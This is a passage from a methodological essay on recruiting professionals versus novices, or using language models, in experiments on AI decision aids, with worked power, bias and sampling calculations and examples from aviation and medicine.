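In a smaller follow-up, eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the actual task in person while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the AI that showed similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants consider them more carefully. The follow-up cannot confirm that thinking aloud had this effect, because it also changed the participants and the setting. Pilots in both flight-planning experiments also thought aloud, so they may have checked the computer's advice more thoroughly than they would have in silence.

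### The case for testing novices

Researchers who test novices need only claim that a simpler task can keep the essential part of the real one, as Doshi-Velez and Kim did for explanations. If a heatmap draws attention to the right place, or people accept advice to save effort, the cause may be something that professionals and novices share. The factory experiment supports this argument. Vaccaro and colleagues' failure to find an effect of participant type also supports it, but less strongly.

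Those who want more professionals in these studies say that researchers seldom check whether a study preserves the essential part of the real situation. Raees and Papangelis argue that studies of online workers give only a general idea of how people make decisions with AI, and that complex tasks given to these workers may not represent the real situation. Ziadeh and Knoche add that online workers want to finish quickly because they are paid for completing tasks. Novices may also want different things from an AI than experts do. In the studies of conversational AI that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, domain experts wanted the system to explain its statistical methods, while lay people asked only for evidence to support its recommendation.

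The groups can also respond differently to advice. A researcher who had tested only the public would have overestimated how much West Point cadets and national security professionals follow advice, although those two groups differed from the public in more than expertise.

Both sides can also cite experiments in which nobody receives advice, such as List's trading study on one side and the evidence on anchoring on the other. These experiments help researchers predict how accurate professionals will be without advice and what they will try to achieve, but they do not measure whether professionals can tell good advice from bad.

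Suppose professionals and students are both right 80% of the time, so an experiment without advice finds no difference between them. Both then receive an aid that is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of theirs. If the professionals switch to the aid's answer in 80% of disagreements when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, their accuracy rises by 9.6 percentage points. If the students switch in half of all disagreements, whether or not the aid is right, their accuracy does not change.

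## Choosing between a few professionals and many novices

Researchers must decide whom to recruit, usually without knowing whether professionals and novices will respond differently to an aid. Recruiting many novices gives a more precise estimate of the aid's effect than recruiting a few professionals, but that estimate may not apply to professionals. With some assumptions, researchers can calculate whether the small sample or the use of novices is likely to cause the larger error.

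### What a fixed budget buys

In their study of diversion airports, Zhang and colleagues paid each pilot 150 euros for about 90 minutes. This rate is typical because pilots are hard to recruit. At that rate, 32 pilots cost 4,800 euros. The same money would pay for 320 online participants at an assumed 15 euros each.

Suppose the researcher gives the aid to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compares the two halves. If the effect is in standard deviations, as with Hedges' g, the standard error with n participants is

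standard error = √(4/n).

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors.

| | 32 pilots | 320 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | 0.99 | 0.31 |

An effect of 0.99 would be unusually large. A study of 32 pilots would probably miss an effect of 0.64, the average gain from AI in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 32 pilots, only an estimate above about 0.7 is statistically significant, so if the true effect is 0.3, every significant estimate in the right direction will be more than double the true effect.

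The online sample is more precise, but it estimates the effect on online participants. Let b be the difference between the true effects in the two populations. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. As an estimate of the effect on pilots, this gives

- pilots: 0 + 4/32 = 0.125
- online participants: b² + 4/320 = b² + 0.0125.

The online sample has the lower expected error only if b² is below 0.1125, meaning the two effects differ by less than about 0.34.

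In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of a heatmap differed between factory workers and online participants by about 0.2 of the factory workers' standard deviation, and between factory workers and radiologists by about 0.5 in Hedges' g. Both figures are uncertain, but they suggest that online participants could be the better choice for a simple visual comparison and the worse choice for reading X-rays.

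The calculation assumes that scores vary equally in both groups, that each sample is a random draw from its population, and that participants' pay is the only cost. If a professional costs P, a novice costs N and the budget is B, novices are the better choice when

b² < 4(P − N)/B.

| Budget in euros | Pilots | Online participants | Novices are better if the effects differ by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
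| 1,200 | 8 | 80 | 0.67 |
| 4,800 | 32 | 320 | 0.34 |
| 19,200 | 128 | 1,280 | 0.17 |
| 48,000 | 320 | 3,200 | 0.11 |

A bigger budget favours professionals, because recruiting more people reduces variance but not bias. Novices' pay hardly affects the threshold. With a budget of 4,800 euros, doubling it to 30 euros lowers the threshold only from 0.34 to 0.32, whereas doubling the pilots' pay raises it to 0.49.

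Minimising squared error is not always the right goal, however. Suppose an aid improves online participants' performance by 0.30 and worsens pilots' by 0.03. The difference of 0.33 is just under the threshold, so the online study has the smaller expected error, but it would probably lead an airline to buy an aid that does not help its pilots. The online study's 95% confidence interval would include the true effect on pilots only about one time in six. A researcher who needs a trustworthy interval, or needs to know whether an aid helps or harms professionals, has reason to test professionals even when novices would give a smaller average error.

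### Who agrees to take part

Studies of professionals rarely use random samples. Zhang et al. recruited pilots through snowball sampling, in which participants refer their colleagues. The pilots had a median age of 31, and few were captains. People who recruit one another may also share an employer or an interest in new technology.

Other researchers reach professionals through an employer, which may choose the staff it can spare or those it wants to show off. Employees may also hesitate to reject a tool that their company is thinking of buying. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) recommends collecting information about members of the target population who did not take part. For example, an airline could supply the rank, age and flying hours of all its pilots. Comparing these with the sample would show whether captains were underrepresented, but not whether participants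 differed from other pilots in attitudes that nobody had recorded.

If professionals who volunteer differ from those who don't, the professional sample is biased too. Suppose the effect on volunteers differs by 0.2 from the effect on pilots in general. With a budget of 4,800 euros, online participants would then be the better choice as long as the effect on them differs from the effect on pilots in general by less than about 0.39, instead of 0.34.

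Software researchers have argued for years about whether students can replace professionals in experiments. According to *The Price of Using Students* (2018), only 139 of 1,752 participants (8%) in recent experiments in three leading journals were professionals. The paper calls for more professionals because companies are unlikely to change their methods based on results from students, whose skill and motivation may differ from those of professionals. It accepts students as a good alternative when using professionals is impractical, provided researchers consider how skill changes the benefit of the method being tested.

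Recruiting professionals does not guarantee better performance. Romano and Sferratore (2025), in *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments*, compared 62 computer science undergraduates with 42 professionals from two multinational companies. Both groups fixed bugs in the same Java program, and the students did better. The conditions differed somewhat between the groups, so the result does not show that students are generally better at this work, but it is a reason to measure skill directly. *Towards a Methodology for Participant Selection in Software Engineering Experiments* (2021) reports that Falessi and colleagues consider a simple division into students and professionals too crude and reject the idea that using professionals solves everything.

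### Credentials and pay

Researchers can recruit professionals more quickly through online platforms, but may be unable to check who they are. For *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) recruited doctors through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each doctor diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms, choosing from four conditions. The researchers excluded participants whose unaided accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, because those participants might have lied about their qualifications.

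This check catches people who guess, who would rarely get more than 12 of 30 cases right. It would not catch a medical student or someone who looked up the symptoms. An impostor could have learned during the session, since the researchers revealed the correct answer after each case and all the cases came from 11 conditions. Excluding low scorers may also remove some real doctors, making the remaining sample look more skilled than the profession. A better method is to check a professional register or set a short test before assigning anyone to a version of the aid.

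A few impostors bias the estimate less than replacing the whole sample with novices would. If a fifth of the "doctors" are laypeople, and the aid's effect on laypeople differs from its effect on doctors by 0.34, the estimate shifts by about 0.07. The researcher still gets fewer professionals than they paid for.

Pay also affects who signs up and what they try to achieve. Srinivasan and Thomason paid doctors 2 dollars plus 10 cents for each correct final diagnosis, up to a total of 5 dollars. Few doctors need that money, so those who accept it may be unusual. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by online workers and found that researchers usually set pay without explaining how. In 47 of the studies, participants received a base payment and a bonus. Kaur and colleagues warn that money can become participants' main motive, replacing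 the stakes of the decision they are meant to imagine.

A bonus can reproduce some of those stakes. If a missed cancer is twice as bad as a false alarm, the researcher could deduct 20 cents for a miss and 10 cents for a false alarm. Novices would then have a reason to weigh errors as a doctor might, removing one possible difference between the groups. Professionals may keep to the priorities of their job regardless of the bonus, and the bonus in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made no clear difference.

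### What four pilots can show

Cockpit studies often have even fewer than 32 pilots. In *Integration of Policy Capturing for Online Support of Pilot Decisions*, Ramon Alaman, Marois and colleagues tested four pilots with an average of 18.8 years' experience. The pilots had to decide whether to land or abort when the aircraft was approaching the runway at the wrong speed or off its proper path. The researchers wanted a computer to learn a pilot's usual decisions so it could give a warning when the pilot departed from them.

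The four pilots made 65 decisions, between 5 and 30 each, of which 63 were usable. The best of seven models predicted them with a reported accuracy of 99.8%. Ramon Alaman and colleagues tested each prediction by training the model on all the other decisions, including those by the same pilot, so the result does not show how well the model would predict a fifth pilot's decisions. They could have tested that by training the model on three pilots' decisions and predicting the fourth's, though four such tests would still be weak evidence about pilots in general. They present the work as a feasibility study and warn that the model may fit these particular decisions too closely.

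Small samples are better for finding problems than for measuring effects. If a proportion p of pilots would notice a fault in a design, the chance that at least one of n pilots notices it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With four pilots, that is 76% for a fault that 30% of pilots would notice, but only 34% for one that 10% would notice. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* describes six pilots evaluating three kinds of computer assistance for rerouting a flight, which raises the chances to 88% and 47%. A study of this size can improve a design before a larger test, but agreement among the participants is weak evidence that the profession would agree. Even if all four pilots in a random sample accept a design, up to about half of all pilots could reject it (the one-sided 95% limit is 53%).

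### Getting more from each professional

The two-group design is wasteful if the same person can work both with and without the aid. Each participant then serves as their own comparison, as in METR's first trial. If the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions is r, the standard error is

√(2(1 − r)/n).

If 32 pilots each work in both conditions and their scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference between conditions is 0.16 standard deviations, the same as for 160 pilots split into two groups. If working in both conditions doubles the session length and the pay, the same budget covers only 16 pilots, but the standard error is still 0.22, compared with 0.35 for 32 pilots split into two groups.

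Using this design for both populations strengthens the case for professionals, because variance becomes a smaller part of the error in both samples and bias matters more. At the original prices, the standard error for 320 online participants falls to 0.05, and the online sample is the better choice only if the effects in the two populations differ by less than 0.15.

Some questions do not suit repeated testing of the same people. Pilots who have already caught a false fire warning will probably be suspicious of the next one, and a doctor may remember an unusual scan. Researchers can change the order of the conditions, use different cases or wait several weeks, but they cannot surprise the same person twice with the same event. Extra cases also do not make up for having few people, as the multi-reader multi-case design shows for radiologists.

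Several laboratories or employers can also run the same study and pool the results. Suppose the true effect varies between airlines with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure). A two-group study of 320 pilots at one airline has a standard error of about 0.23 as an estimate for airlines in general. Spreading the same number of pilots equally over ten airlines reduces the standard error to about 0.13 and lets the researchers see how much the effect varies.

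Pooled studies do not always find that the study population matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replications of Psychological Findings Don't Appear to Hinge on Study-Population Differences* describes Many Labs 2, in which 186 researchers repeated 28 experiments. Characteristics of the people tested did not explain why some findings failed to replicate. This supports using easily recruited participants to study general psychological mechanisms, but it is weaker evidence about decision aids, because professionals can know things about the task that novices don't.

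### Training novices and confirming on professionals

Researchers can make novices more like professionals by teaching them a simplified part of the job. Air traffic control suits this approach because one of its central judgements, whether two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, can be tested as a separate computer task. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used such a task with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. Compared with working without an aid, participants were more accurate when the advice was correct and made more errors when it was wrong.

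To examine how the advice entered the decision, Loft also fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each answer until there is enough to choose one. With the 95% aid, participants treated the advice as evidence for an answer. With the 75% aid, they used it mainly as a prompt to think. This kind of analysis needs many decisions from each person. An aid that is right 95% of the time fails once in 20 trials, so observing 40 failures takes about 800 trials. Few employers would release a controller for that long, but a researcher could train students to do the task.

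The training has to be long enough to produce skill, and five practice rounds, as in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, are probably too few. A researcher could instead train novices until they are as accurate as professionals, but the novices would still lack a pilot's memory of how an engine fire looks or a controller's sense of responsibility for the passengers.

The next step is to test professionals. *What does it mean to be "representative"?* (2022) separates generalising an estimate from generalising an interpretation. A drug's effect on cells in a dish, for example, may reveal a mechanism that also works in patients, even though it is not an estimate of the drug's effect on them. Finding out whether the mechanism carries over requires a test in the target population, especially when the original sample was very different. Similarly, a study of students might suggest that advice works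 better after people have formed their own view, and a smaller study of pilots could then test that claim.

Srinivasan and Thomason used a similar design, with laypeople answering school science questions (30 per condition) and doctors making diagnoses (20 per condition). Everyone rated their trust in the AI after each question. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. In both tasks, the researchers reduced inappropriate reliance by showing reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. The similar results in both groups support the general idea, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison of effect sizes.

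Screening ideas on novices can also lead researchers to drop one that would have helped professionals. Ramon Alaman and colleagues cite one study in which displaying an aid's confidence improved expert pilots' decisions and another in which it had no effect on novices. The studies used different aids, so expertise may not explain the difference. But a researcher who tested the display only on novices might have dropped it without trying it with pilots.

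A researcher can also split the budget and combine the results. Suppose that, before the study, the difference between the true effects on pilots and online participants is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a standard deviation of 0.34. Spending 4,800 euros on either group alone then gives a typical error of about 0.35 for the effect on pilots. Splitting the money between two-group experiments with 16 pilots and 160 online participants, and giving the pilots' result about 35% of the weight, reduces the typical error to 0.30. However, the split study is a weak test of the assumption about how much the groups differ, because it has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of a full standard deviation between them.

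### Language models in place of pilots

Language models may seem an attractive substitute for pilots in studies because they cost almost nothing to question. In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues compared 36 professional pilots, 36 people with no flying experience and a small language model on six hypothetical choices. The table shows the percentage who chose the riskier option.

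| Choice | Pilots | Laypeople | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the weather radar | 0 | 22 | 100 |
| Continue despite a risk of serious failure | 0 | 31 | 100 |
| Fly through a storm that could damage the aircraft | 0 | 47 | 100 |
| Risk 20 people already rescued to try to save 30 more | 0 | 18 | 100 |
| Gamble to avoid certain deaths | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Gamble instead of saving a certain number of people | 43 | 47 | 0 |

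The model chose the risky option in all three flying decisions, while no pilot did. Averaged over the six questions, laypeople differed from pilots by 26 percentage points and the model by 74. But the model matched the pilots better than laypeople did on a classic psychology problem, the gamble to avoid certain deaths. A researcher who had tested the model only on that problem might have considered it a good substitute for pilots.

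This evidence comes from one model with about 3 billion parameters, which is tiny compared with today's leading models. De Morais and colleagues treat it as a single case, so its 100% is not a rate among many independent participants. They nevertheless report p-values below 0.005 for differences between the pilots and the model. With one model answer, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/37, or about 0.03, even if all 36 pilots disagree with the model. The evidence for differences between pilots and laypeople on the flying questions is much stronger.

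A better model could come closer to pilots' answers, but asking it more questions would not show whether it had. A million answers would reduce the variance almost to zero but leave b² unchanged. On the earlier assumptions, unlimited answers from a model would give a more accurate estimate than 32 pilots only if the model's effect differed from pilots' by less than 0.35, and measuring that difference requires pilots. The six questions also asked what people would do without an aid, so a model that answered them correctly might still respond to bad advice quite differently from a pilot. Until researchers have compared models with pilots on this, models are better suited to finding confusing wording in a questionnaire than to replacing the people who will answer it.

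### When novices are the right sample

Novices are the target population when a study's conclusion is about people without training, such as patients using a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor. A randomised trial reported in 2026 tested novices in a biology laboratory to find out whether AI helps untrained people do the work, which a sample of experienced biologists could not have shown.

Researchers who recruit novices still have to check participants' technical background. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 studies in which people used or judged AI explanations. Of the 152 studies intended for lay users only, 107 gave no sign that the researchers had asked about this background. Online workers who program in their spare time may understand an AI's output better than most of the public.

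### What a report should say about its scope

Peters and Carman found that 68% of the 220 papers contained at least one conclusion about people or users in general, and 88% gave no reason for their sample size. Their standard was strict, since they counted a single broad sentence even if the paper stated limits elsewhere. They suggest writing that participants "preferred" an explanation, not that people "prefer" it. The past tense is more accurate, but readers also need to know who the authors think the result applies to, and why.

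In 2017 the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of "constraints on generality". FORRT's *Constraints on Generality (COG)* explains that the statement identifies and justifies the target population and the conditions under which the authors expect the result to hold. Readers may assume that the authors don't expect anything they leave out to matter. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) adds that stating the limits beforehand avoids later arguments about whether a new study fairly repeated the old one.

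*Inferencing into the void* (2018) points out that, as well as people, the population in software research includes tasks and settings, which researchers seldom describe formally. For a decision aid, the statement should also cover the software version and how often its advice was wrong. SPSP's *guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* recommend leaving room for limits that later research may discover. *Know your population and know your model* (2019) suggests using the statement to decide which characteristics to measure and adjust for when applying a result to another population.

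A statement for an invented study of airline captains might read:

> The target population is captains who fly short-haul jets for European airlines. The participants were 24 captains who volunteered from two of these airlines, and the researchers checked their licences. Each captain worked alone in a desktop simulator, choosing diversion airports in four cases with the aid and four without. The aid gave poor advice in one of its four cases, probably far more often than it would in service. The direction of the effect should hold for captains with similar training who use the same version of the aid, because the poor advice conflicted with knowledge that they all need for their work. The size of the effect may change with a second pilot in the cockpit, after months of use, or when poor advice is rarer. The sample is too small to show whether the effect depends on age or experience. The study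 provides no evidence about first officers, later versions of the software or accident rates.
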